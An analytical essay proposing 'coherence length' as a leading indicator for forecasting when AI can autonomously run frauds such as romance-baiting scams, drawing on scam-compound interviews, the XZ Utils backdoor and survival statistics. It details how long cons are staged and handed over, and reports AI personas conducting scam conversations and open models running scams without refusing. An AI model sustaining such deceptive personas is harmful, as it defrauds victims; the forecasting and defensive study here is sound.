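# Coherence length as a leading indicator for forecasting AI misuse thresholds

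## What a coherence-based misuse forecast claims

A phishing email attempts a fraud in a single message. The sender poses as a bank or an employer and asks the reader to click a link or type a password. A romance-baiting scam can take three months. The fraudster poses as a possible partner or friend, writes to the victim day after day, and brings up investment only when the victim trusts them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) divides the scam into a "Hook" (mass messages that find receptive people), a "Line" (weeks or months of building trust) and a "Sinker" (the victim pays into a fake investment platform). Throughout the Line, the fraudster has to keep the invented person's job, family and past consistent, because the victim remembers them.

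This contrast suggests a way to forecast when AI will take over different kinds of fraud. A model's coherence length is the number of messages, or the elapsed time, over which it keeps its persona, stated facts and goal consistent. The hypothesis is that each category of fraud requires a minimum coherence length, and that AI can carry it out once models reach that minimum. If L(t) is the coherence length of the best model available to criminals at date t, and m is the minimum for a given fraud, the forecast date is the first t at which L(t) ≥ m.

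The forecast has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, coherence is necessary but not sufficient. AI cannot run the fraud before L reaches m, but cost, safeguards or lack of interest may hold criminals back for years afterwards. On the strong reading, coherence is the last missing requirement, so the misuse begins at roughly the time L reaches m. The weak reading gives only an earliest date, but that is still of some use to a bank deciding what it can leave for later.

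Both readings imply predictions that could turn out false. Criminals should automate short frauds before long ones. An advance that mainly helps models retain information for weeks should let criminals automate long cons sooner, but have little effect on when they can automate phishing. When criminals try to automate a long con too early, the attempts should fail because the model contradicts itself. If they fail mostly because banks block the transfers or the model refuses to take part, something other than coherence determines when long cons can be automated.

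### Models, context windows, scaffolds and agents

A language model learns from a very large body of text how to continue a sequence of words. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and keep to a role. The model does not retain the conversation between replies. Each time it answers, it works from the text it receives, and the context window limits how much text that can be, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A long correspondence may overflow the window, or it may fit and still confuse the model. In *Vending-Bench*, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, Backlund and Petersson (2025) found no clear link between breakdowns and the moment the window filled up. So a bigger window does not guarantee a longer coherence length.

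A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools, timing and instructions. It might save a summary of yesterday's conversation and give it to the model today. A model with a scaffold that lets it take one action after another towards a goal is an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as "systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight". Coherence length is therefore a property of the model and scaffold together, and a criminal group with a good scaffold could achieve a much longer coherence length than published measurements of the bare model show.

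### What an indicator has to do to count as leading

Economists call a quantity a leading indicator if it changes before the outcome they want to predict, by a usable and fairly stable interval called the lead time. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) developed its leading indicators in the 1970s to give early signals of turning points in the economy. *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators* (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012) explains how they are chosen. The OECD wants average leads of six to nine months with little variation, and it checks the median lead as well as the mean because a few odd cases can distort a mean. It marks a series down for missing turning points or signalling ones that never come. Even a series with a good record must have an economic reason to change before the economy does.

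An indicator should also tell the forecaster something that cheaper information does not. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, put this as a regression, which in its simplest form is

Y(t+1) = b₀ + b₁X(t) + b₂Y(t) + error

where Y is the thing to forecast and X is the candidate indicator. Most series predict themselves fairly well, so the question is whether b₁ differs from zero once Y's own past is in the equation. The tougher version imitates real forecasting: fit the equation on data up to some date, forecast the next period, move forward and repeat, then compare the squared errors with those of a forecast that ignores X.

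Stock and Watson reviewed 93 articles and working papers and ran their own tests on as many as 43 variables in each of seven countries. Their results are a reason to be cautious about any promising new indicator. Predictors that did well in one period often did badly in the next, and statistical significance in the original sample was almost no help in judging whether a relation would last. For example, the gap between long and short interest rates seemed to predict American output well until researchers found that the relation had weakened after 1985. Taking the median of many single-indicator forecasts avoided the worst of this instability.

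In the case of fraud, the outcome is a misuse threshold, the point at which a category of misuse becomes worthwhile for a given kind of actor using AI. AI developers use a related but narrower term, "capability threshold". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets this at the point where a model would make someone much better able to do severe harm than existing tools would. A misuse threshold depends on the actor's costs and alternatives as well as on what the model adds, so two gangs with the same model can face different misuse thresholds.

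The economists' tests are awkward to apply to fraud, partly because each category of fraud becomes workable for AI roughly once. Recessions recur, so a forecaster can count hits and false alarms. A fraud forecaster can only build a track record by counting across categories, of which there are few.

Almost everything in AI has risen at the same time, including coherence length, general benchmark scores and the number of users, and any rising series will precede any later event. Showing that coherence length rose before scammers began using AI for long cons is therefore very weak evidence that it predicts misuse. The indicator has to predict misuse better than simple alternatives such as the calendar date, the price of a message or a general capability score, which is probably the hardest of the tests to pass.

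It is also not obvious why coherence length would rise before misuse does. If a fraud became common just as L reached m, coherence length would be what the OECD calls a coincident indicator, one that moves within about two months of the outcome either way. There are two ways it could give earlier warning. Criminals may take time to adopt what the models can already do, in which case the lead time depends on how criminals organise themselves and could shrink without warning. Or the forecaster can extend the trend in L to predict when it will reach m, in which case any error in the trend carries over to the forecast.

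How much warning an indicator needs to give depends on who will act on it. A Bank for International Settlements working paper, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), judges indicators by their usefulness for a policymaker's decision, considering when the warning comes and the costs and benefits of acting on it. The gap between credit and its usual share of national income was the best indicator in the paper at long horizons, but not at short ones. A bank that can retrain its fraud team in a month and a legislature that needs two years might likewise want different indicators.

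### Assisted and autonomous misuse

The hypothesis is mainly about autonomous misuse, in which AI runs a whole stage of a fraud, or the whole fraud, without a person in each conversation. It is less about assisted misuse, in which a person runs the fraud and uses AI for parts of it.

The first is already routine. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, using software built on American companies' AI models. His records show some 50,000 targets in a month. All 34 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 on reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish, translate or draft replies.

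When a scammer uses a model to draft chat replies, the scammer keeps the conversation consistent. He can scroll back, notice that "Ella", his persona, has already mentioned a sister, and correct the draft. The model only needs to produce one good reply at a time. Assisted misuse can therefore grow enormously without any increase in coherence length, and a forecaster who counts all "AI-enabled fraud" together will misjudge how well the indicator works.

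Autonomous misuse would change the labour. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people and found that 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line. The researchers knew of reports that AI already automated the Hook, but of none that it ran the whole Line. They expect senior human specialists to keep handling the Sinker even after the other stages are automated. A sensible forecast would therefore specify a stage, and coherence ought to matter most in the Line.

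The boundary is getting harder to draw. In September 2026, KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reported the AI company Anthropic's finding that more than 4,700 AI personas had interacted with 25,000 people. According to iMagazine's *Przerażająca ewolucja oszustw randkowych* (2026), a Polish account of Anthropic's findings, AI conducts the conversations and a human steps in only briefly, as a "layer of authenticity". That is much closer to autonomous misuse than anything Koorimannil did. It does not settle the hypothesis, because the counts of personas and people do not show how long each persona had to stay coherent.

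### Three clocks

People measure the length of an AI's work in at least three ways: the number of messages or tokens, calendar time, and the working time a human expert would need for the same job. Much confusion comes from swapping one measure for another.

In a hypothetical scam, the scammer and victim exchange 30 messages a day for 90 days, and a person would spend about a minute on each message. The scam lasts three months, contains 2,700 messages, and takes about 45 hours of human work. A model that "stays coherent for 45 hours" might or might not be able to carry it out, depending on whether those hours measure elapsed time or human work.

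Simulations widen the gap between the time a task represents and the time a model actually runs. A typical Vending-Bench run took 5 to 10 real hours and about 25 million tokens, and one model completed 222 simulated days within its limit of 2,000 messages. Because those days were simulated, no customer had months to notice inconsistencies in what the owner said.

The best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, uses the third clock. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given reliability. METR warns that this is not how long an agent can act on its own. It also does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them up.

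Under that rule, the invented con above could count as one 45-hour task or as 2,700 one-minute tasks. It is closer to one long task if each reply depends on the whole history in ways that no summary can capture. But if a page of notes about the persona and the victim is enough to write the next message, it is closer to many short tasks, and AI would be able to carry out the fraud far sooner than the 45-hour figure implies. We can't settle this using METR's tasks because, as METR (2026) acknowledges, none of them involves a back-and-forth with a human.

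Even research on misuse uses the term "time horizon" inconsistently. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists it with money and technical skill as an attribute of the attacker. In that sense, a long time horizon means that the attacker is patient, which is unrelated to how capable a model is.

### Where the idea comes from

The fraud half of the idea goes back at least to April 2023, when Schneier and Raghavan argued in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that tests of AI-written phishing emails were missing the real danger. The hard part of a scam was the labour of persuading people to pay, which in long scams takes "weeks or even months", rather than finding people who answer the first email. They cited Cormac Herley's 2012 explanation that scam emails are obviously dubious because a bad story drives away sceptics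 before they can waste the scammer's time. With cheap language models, a scammer could talk to the sceptics too, in hundreds or thousands of conversations at once.

Schneier and Raghavan, however, wrote as though the models of 2023 could already do the job, and did not think coherence was the obstacle. They regarded confident invention as an asset in a con artist. Their view competes with the coherence hypothesis as much as it anticipates it. The lack of reports of a fully automated Line more than two years later counts somewhat against their timing, but it does not show that a lack of coherence was the reason. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed named cost as the main barrier, because trafficked labour was still cheaper.

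The other half came from forecasting, where *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposed rating AI by the time span over which it matches people. A "t-AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t. A one-second system answers trivia, a one-hour system writes short articles, and a one-month system can carry out a plan such as founding a startup. Ngo considered coherence over time a very difficult problem because longer episodes take a model further from its training data, require more computing power, and yield less data.

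In the comments, Ngo turned this into a forecast. He took a day as roughly 10,000 seconds, assumed existing systems were coherent for one second, and guessed that this would grow tenfold every year and a half. Four such gains take six years, so he expected coherence over several days in six to seven years, or about 2029 to 2030. He called the answer "very haphazard". His rate is a doubling about every five and a half months, close to the six to seven months that METR later measured, mostly on software tasks.

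Two commenters in the same discussion raised objections. One expected the rate itself to accelerate, as skill at medium-length tasks carried over to long ones and AI sped up AI research. The other doubted that length was the right thing to measure, arguing that inventing a new kind of laser sensor and following a very long fictional plot could each take a month, but the plot is far easier for AI. Ngo replied that AI would still become able to do different month-long tasks closer together in time than one would otherwise expect. The second objection is more serious for fraud. Keeping up a false identity for three months looks much more like following a plot than like inventing a sensor, so a forecast based on a general measure of coherence length could easily predict AI-run long cons too late.

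John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated that long-term coherence was what capable models still lacked, and by 2025 Backlund and Petersson had built Vending-Bench to measure it. The related work in *AutoVend* (2026) includes a family of simulated shops and supermarkets. These are scored mainly on financial performance, which is a poor guide to whether a model can keep up a false identity in front of someone who is paying attention.

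As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a forecast that uses coherence length to predict when a fraud category will open and then checks that date against what criminals did. Two papers contain parts of such a forecast. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) suggests the mechanism, that long-term planning could help models "maintain consistency across extended engagements", but it tests the help a model gives a human criminal. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) has the right structure, using indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate expected harm, but applies it to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

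The closest work on the fraud itself is *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026), a study released a few days ago that costed AI-run romance scams in a synthetic online environment. Very small models could not run the scams independently, and the leading models' safety features remained effective. Mid-sized open models could run the scams and did not refuse, at less than a tenth of the cost of human labour. The study sorts models by size, safeguards and price, the kind of simpler predictors that coherence length would have to outperform.

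## How much coherence each kind of fraud requires

The forecast needs a minimum coherence length, m, for each kind of fraud. Nobody has measured m directly, so a forecaster has to infer it from researchers' data on how long real frauds last, how many messages they contain and, in one case, who does the typing.

*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler et al., 2025), a study in which an AI system posed as a victim to keep real scammers talking, sorts scams into three classes by length of interaction. Scammers send the shortest kind in bulk, as one or a few urgent messages about something like a fake prize or parcel fee, and can often profit without dealing with anyone individually. In tech-support and account-recovery scams, the middle class, the scammer has to keep a conversation going until the victim gives up remote access, a password or a first payment, which usually takes days at most.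 Both classes generally bring in less than $2,000 per victim. Long cons, the third class, take weeks or months and can bring in tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars per victim.

Conversational scams seem to be growing faster than other kinds. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analyzed 175,430 mobile messaging scams that people described on Reddit. Scams that need a reply grew by about 100% a year, compared with 57% for those that need only a click. Some of this growth may be due to people reporting more scams.

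The table below adds detail to this rough sorting. The duration for false-identity jobs comes from the security company Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), and the one for open-source software comes from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a chronology of a plot to plant a backdoor. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier so that an employee sends a payment, has no comparable source. The closest available data come from *Send to which account?* (2025), a test of another automated system that keeps scammers talking. Its 1,285 exchanges had a median of nine messages over 4.37 days, but they were not specifically business email compromise. "Est." marks a rough estimate not based on measurement.

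| Fraud | Elapsed time | Messages | Facts to keep consistent | Tolerance for slips | Can someone else take over? | Source of the duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk phishing | Minutes to hours (est.) | One or a few | The organisation it imitates, the pretext | High: the sender can ignore failures (est.) | Little to hand over (est.) | Estimate; message count from Spokoyny and colleagues |
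| Short phone scam | Minutes to days | Tens to hundreds of spoken turns (est.) | The caller's role, the pretext, the steps so far | Low: no time to look things up (est.) | Yes: an automated lure, then a live operator | Spokoyny and colleagues |
| Business email compromise | Days to weeks (est.) | 2 to 20 (est.) | Names, invoice details, the existing email thread | Low: the employee can ring the real person (est.) | Yes: the thread is the record (est.) | Estimate |
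| Romance-baiting | Weeks to months | Hundreds to thousands (est.) | The persona's job, family and past, and whatever the victim has said | High once the victim trusts the persona (est.) | Yes: between operators, then to senior staff | Gressel and colleagues |
| Job under a false identity | Median of 122 days before detection | Hundreds to thousands (est.) | Name, work history, location, working hours | Medium (est.) | Partly: video meetings tie the job to a face (est.) | Mandiant |
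| Trust-building in open-source software (XZ Utils) | 29 months | More than 500 patches, plus emails and reviews | Name, email address, reasons given for changes | High: small slips in name and address passed | Probably: most of the record is public (est.) | *Timeline of the xz open source attack* |

These durations measure different things. A romance-baiting scam takes weeks or months to reach the large payments, so its duration is reasonably close to what the fraud requires. The 122 days for false-identity jobs is how long North Korean IT workers typically lasted in the cases Mandiant investigated. But someone who collects one month's salary under a false name has already made money, so the minimum could be about a month.

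The message count for romance-baiting is also uncertain. Spokoyny and colleagues' system conversed with 568 scammer accounts over seven weeks in the summer of 2025. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest reached 487 messages over 46 days. At those rates, a three-month con would contain roughly 500 to 950 messages, far fewer than the 2,700 in the hypothetical scam described earlier. But seven weeks is too short to observe a three-month con, and a victim in love probably writes more than a research system that deliberately delays its replies.

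Some scammers in the study moved quickly. In one 28-day conversation, the scammer asked to change apps on day 5, brought up Bitcoin within the next few days, and pushed the "victim" to install a trading app on day 12. Scammers who shared payment details or a cryptocurrency address typically did so after about 75 messages. Few conversations got that far, and only 3% included a cryptocurrency address.

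### Inside a romance-baiting operation

The best source on how a criminal organisation divides its work, which message counts cannot show, is a study by Gressel and colleagues. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia and five victims. Most of the 115 insiders in low-level jobs were trafficking survivors. The other 30 insiders included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and interviewed only those who were physically safe, so the sample probably leans towards people who had got out.

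In the Hook, workers send "wrong number" texts or write from social media accounts registered with bought identities. One survivor described having to collect, within the first few conversations, the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decided whether to continue. The operation therefore already has a file on the victim when the Line begins.

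During the Line, workers write every day, and often several work on the same victim. They follow playbooks that cover what to say, how to answer objections and how to keep up the persona. "We just had to copy and paste", one survivor recalled, although the training also covered how to give the target "emotional value". Operations also pick personas that are easy to maintain. Another survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, partly because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it. Choosing a persona that attracts few questions leaves workers fewer facts to keep consistent, so the scam requires less coherence.

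Once the victim trusts the persona, the worker who spent weeks building the relationship has to pass the conversation to senior staff, who run the Sinker. In the division of labor that the researchers mapped, the 13% of staff outside the Hook and the Line also handled management, money laundering and technical infrastructure, so fewer than 13% take the victims' money.

Insiders consistently described the Sinker as short but decisive, and said syndicates reserve it for their most skilled operators because a mistake could waste weeks of grooming. The senior operator takes over a persona whose long history was written by someone else, at the point when a mistake would do the most damage. Syndicates do this routinely, which is probably the best available evidence that a long con can survive a change of operator.

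There is less evidence on how many mistakes a victim will forgive. In the seven-day experiment from the same paper, when an AI partner forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, it recovered with a simple excuse. The participants had no money at stake, so victims might be less forgiving in the Sinker than in the Line.

### What the insiders said about AI

All 34 insiders interviewed about AI used ChatGPT daily. To get a draft reply, workers pasted in the victim's latest messages or the entire conversation, so the model didn't have to retain anything between replies.

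Automation was at the pilot stage. Fewer than 35% of the interviews mentioned it, which put it in the researchers' lowest band. The pilots included AI-written variations on the opening message, shared libraries of prompts, and small tests in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. Such tests are a step towards autonomous misuse because one person supervises more conversations than they could type themselves.

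If the insiders were right that cost was the main barrier, that is evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis. But they may not have known enough to judge.

Staff at a syndicate that used AI only for greetings and drafts had little chance of running into a coherence limit, because they never saw how a model working on its own behaves on day 40 of a con. The interviews are also more than a year old, and the 4,700 AI personas reported in September 2026 suggest that some groups have since given AI a larger role.

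### The XZ Utils backdoor

The longest con in the table targeted XZ Utils, a file-compression library that many Linux systems depend on. In 2021, a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch, and more followed. The next spring, two other accounts began to complain on the mailing list about slow progress and to press for a new maintainer. Their email addresses have turned up nowhere else, so the accounts were probably fake. By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. The attacker then waited almost 14 months before adding a hidden backdoor that would have let them run commands on other people's servers.

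Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, went through the project's code changes, emails and discussions, and found that only eight of the changes were malicious. Most of Jia Tan's contributions were to documentation and translations, apparently with the help of automatic tools. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) puts Jia Tan's total at more than 500 patches across several projects.

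Very little of this required remembering a long story. Other developers can judge a patch on its own merits, and whoever was writing as Jia Tan could look up most of what "he" had said before in the public archive, although he and Collin also worked together off the list. He did slip in 2022, when a change in June carried a different email address and one in December carried the name "Jia Cheong Tan", but neither seems to have aroused suspicion at the time. The plot failed in March 2024 because Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were using an unusual amount of processing power.

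The attacker did have to keep the same aim for more than two years. An AI agent in the same position would have to do ordinary maintenance work month after month while still pursuing a purpose that appeared nowhere in the public record. It could store the purpose in private notes, but deciding when to act on it is harder. Przymus and Durieux point out that the attacker struck during a busy period shortly before major Linux releases.

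### The longest stretch one operator carries

The value of m is probably much lower than the time a fraud takes from start to finish, which is perhaps three months for romance-baiting and 29 months for an attack like the one on XZ Utils. Some of that time passes without any messages. The longest exchange in *Send to which account?* lasted 139 days and contained 20 messages. Even in a busy conversation, much of the consistency comes from scripts, records and handovers.

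A better measure is the longest stretch that one operator has to carry. If a con of N messages passes through k operators, who send and receive n₁, n₂, …, nₖ messages, the calendar approach sets m = N. If each operator leaves good enough notes for the next, the requirement is only

m = max(n₁, n₂, …, nₖ)

Suppose, for illustration, that the Hook takes 150 messages of the hypothetical 2,700-message con, the Line 2,250 and the Sinker 300. If three workers share the Line equally, the longest stretch any one worker handles is 750 messages, or 28% of the total. If coherence length doubled every six months, a forecaster who used 2,700 messages instead of 750 as the required coherence length would predict the misuse threshold about 11 months too late.

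For an AI, starting afresh from a saved summary is much like a change of shift. A scaffold could do this every morning, which would cut the longest stretch to a day's 30 messages and make the fraud look easy, but each handover could lose information. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of dropping a detail that the victim later asks about. A con with four handovers would then have a 96% chance of avoiding such a loss. A 90-day con with 89 handovers, one for each new morning, would have only a 41% chance. Short stretches therefore help only if the notes are very good or the victim is forgiving.

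Measuring by stretches might also change the predicted order in which AI takes over different frauds. A human phone scammer has no time to consult notes during a call, so a 40-minute call could demand more unaided consistency than a week of texting. The difference between calls and texting may matter less for software, which can read its notes almost instantly.

Finding real values for n would require chat logs that identify who was typing. The transcripts that Spokoyny and colleagues collected come from the victim's side, so they don't show when one person hands the chat to another if the handover is done well.

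### Why intrusion times are a poor substitute

Security researchers have better data on how long hackers stay inside computer networks. Zhang uses some of it in a taxonomy that rates threat actors on six attributes, including how long they pursue a harmful aim, counting preparation. Zhang divides this duration into five tiers: under a day, a day to a week, a week to a month, one to six months, and longer. The tiers are based partly on 272 terrorism cases with usable dates and partly on Mandiant's figures for dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a network before detection. The median dwell time in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less, and about 12% lasted more than six months.

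Zhang designed the taxonomy for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so applying it to fraud would require care. A romance-baiting compound would fall in the tier of one to six months. With hundreds of staff, it would also get the highest rating for organisation, and this organisation lets each worker handle only part of a con. The time tier alone would therefore overstate the coherence each worker needs.

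A more basic problem with dwell time is that it starts when the intruder gets in, and most of the deception in a long con comes before that. The dwell time of the XZ Utils backdoor would be the 34 days it was in the code before Freund reported it, which leaves out the nearly 28 months the intruder had spent building trust.

The end of the interval is no more informative, because it depends on how well the defenders monitor their network and sometimes on the attackers' own plans. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers, who wanted to be paid. Several groups may also share one intrusion. In 2025, the median time for one group to hand access to the next was 22 seconds.

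Most intruders also have no persona to keep up. Intrusions involving one stealthy backdoor, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, but a hidden program doesn't have to hold a conversation. The North Korean IT workers are the exception because they deal with colleagues while they are inside, so their median of 122 days is the most relevant of Mandiant's figures for fraud. Zhang acknowledges that dwell time and the terrorism data cover different phases of an attack, and treats both as rough proxies. For a long con, researchers would need to measure the time from first contact to first payment and note each change of operator.

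## Defining coherence length as a number

If a fraud requires one operator to handle m consecutive messages, a model's coherence length must also be measured in messages. The forecaster also needs a rule for deciding when a conversation has stopped being coherent, and a way to summarize many conversations that break down at different points as one number.

### What counts as a failure

A model playing "Ella" can fail in three ways. It can break character and start to write like a customer-service assistant. It can get a fact wrong, for example by telling the victim that Ella is an only child after mentioning a sister. Or it can lose track of its goal, for example by giving the victim sincere career advice for three weeks.

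Researchers usually measure these separately. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) scored models playing fictional characters on their knowledge of the character's background, their style and whether they stayed in character. All three scores declined over more than 100 rounds as the models returned to their default manner. To catch contradictions, *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to compare each line with the persona's description and with every earlier line. A line fails if it conflicts with any earlier line, so the thousandth line must be consistent with 999 others.

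For goals, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio, told them to maximise profit, and pressed them to favour low emissions instead. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

which is 0 for an agent that sticks to its goal and 1 for one that has abandoned it.

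Coherence length has to count the messages up to the first unrepaired slip of any kind, and none of these scores does that. Abdulhai and colleagues average over lines, so a 200-line conversation that scores 0.98 contains four bad lines, but a con might have ended at the first of them or survived all four. Menon and colleagues let an agent's drift return to zero once it resumes its goal. That is reasonable for goals, since a victim is unlikely to mind if a scammer doesn't pursue money for a week, but 50 consistent messages won't make the victim forget a contradiction. A test that covers only persona, only facts or only goals will also overstate coherence length, because it misses the other kinds of slip.

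### The survival curve

Let S(n) be the share of conversations still coherent after n messages. It starts at 100% and never rises. L50 is the length at which S(n) falls to 50%, and L10 is the longer length at which it falls to 10%.

Many tests stop before half the conversations have failed. Statisticians call a run censored if it ends while the model is still coherent, because it gives only a lower bound on how long the model would have lasted. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 trials of a 20-step test based on the marshmallow experiment, in which an agent can take a small reward now or hold out for a bigger one. In about 82% of trials the agent held out to the end, so S(20) is about 0.82 and L50 is more than 20 steps.

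The usual way to handle censored runs is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies to conversations of up to ten turns:

S(n) = product of (1 − dᵢ/rᵢ) over every message i ≤ n at which some conversation fails

Here dᵢ is the number of conversations that fail at message i, and rᵢ is the number that were still coherent and under observation just before it. Suppose a lab starts 100 conversations. Ten fail at message 50, another 30 stop at message 100 because the budget runs out, and 6 of the remaining 60 fail at message 150. Then S(150) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Counting the 30 unfinished conversations as survivors would give 0.84, and excluding them would give 0.77.

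The estimator assumes that conversations that stop early were no more likely to fail than those that continue. This is doubtful in a fraud, because a victim who stops replying may be busy or may have become suspicious. *EmoHarbor* (2026), a test of emotional support, has the same problem with simulated users who leave early, and counts their departures as failures of the model since most left because the support was poor. A forecaster could calculate L50 twice, first counting departures as failures and then as censored runs, and report the range.

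### If the risk never changes

The hazard, h(n), is the chance that a conversation which has been coherent so far fails at message n. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, who studied how long models stick to a correct answer under pressure, give the link between hazard and survival:

S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

If the hazard is small and the same at every message, this simplifies to

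S(n) = (1 − h)ⁿ ≈ exp(−hn)

Setting S(n) to 0.5 gives L50 = 0.693/h, and setting it to 0.1 gives L10 = 2.303/h, so L10 is always about 3.3 times L50.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. He found that this model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. The length at which an agent succeeds with probability p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the length at which it succeeds with probability q, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to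 Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put it at between a sixth and a quarter, somewhat shorter than Ord's model predicts.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived nearly the same formula from the accuracy of single steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake is fatal, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

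H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. On a benchmark of single replies, its score would rise by less than one percentage point, so coherence length could grow tenfold while ordinary scores appeared to stall.

The same arithmetic makes L50 very sensitive to measurement error. Suppose the true hazard is 0.002, which gives an L50 of 347 messages, and the AI judge wrongly flags 1% of good messages as failures. The apparent hazard is then about 0.012 and the apparent L50 is 58. Judge error is a realistic worry because when Luz de Araujo and colleagues checked their judge against a human rater, agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

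If the hazard were constant, short tests would be enough. The best estimate of h would be the number of failures divided by the number of messages observed, so 1,000 conversations of 20 messages would be as informative as 20 conversations of 1,000. The marshmallow results would imply an L50 of about 72 steps, although no run lasted more than 20. This assumption is the main reason people are tempted to use short tests for long cons.

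### Whether it does change

Ord himself gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepted a better description of METR's data, the Weibull curve:

S(n) = exp(−(n/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. All the AI models had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and humans had about 0.37. If conversations behave like this, one that gets through its first week without failing is less likely to fail in its second week than it was in its first.

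But the average hazard can also fall when the hazard in each conversation stays constant. If half of all victims ask few questions, with a hazard of 0.001 per message, and half ask many, with a hazard of 0.01, the average hazard starts at 0.0055. By message 500, nearly all the conversations with victims who ask many questions have failed, and the average among the remaining conversations is about 0.0011. Ord noted in 2025 that a mix of easy and hard tasks could have this effect.

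Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the two explanations can't be distinguished from METR's success curves alone, however much data METR collects. The same kind of curve can result from a falling, constant or rising hazard, depending on how much the tasks differ. Repeated runs of the same task help because if an agent nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others, differences between tasks account for much of the apparent decline in hazard. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard, and for several leading models the hazard seemed to rise.

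That result also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption by giving a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, a chain of calculations in which each answer feeds into the next. The model got a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps formed the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them right in 573. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the difference. On a second model, with chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 percentage points. So asking for a longer task can make even its beginning harder, and results from short conversations may overstate how well a model will do in long ones.

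The hazard can also rise because of earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total, then edited the conversation to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The larger that share, the more new mistakes the models made, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Menon and colleagues found that several models that kept to their goals for 30 steps on their own began to drift after taking over from a weaker model that had already drifted. In a con, one slip could therefore make the next more likely.

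Other results fit neither a steady rise nor a steady fall. In *Drift No More?* (2025), Dongre, Rossi and colleagues found that models' departures from their instructions levelled off, but their conversations lasted only about ten turns. Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw personas fade over a hundred turns. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), a test of following instructions across changing topics, the steepest losses came at turns 4–5 and 11–12. Li and colleagues found that an abrupt change between one prompt and the next raised the hazard sharply, while more total change went with a lower hazard. They suggest that models adapt, but it could equally be that the conversations that survived many changes were sturdier from the start.

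In a con, some messages are probably riskier than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the errors that matter in AI-written text are concentrated in a small share of the words. Similarly, 100 good-morning messages probably carry less risk than one message in which the victim asks what Ella's sister is called.

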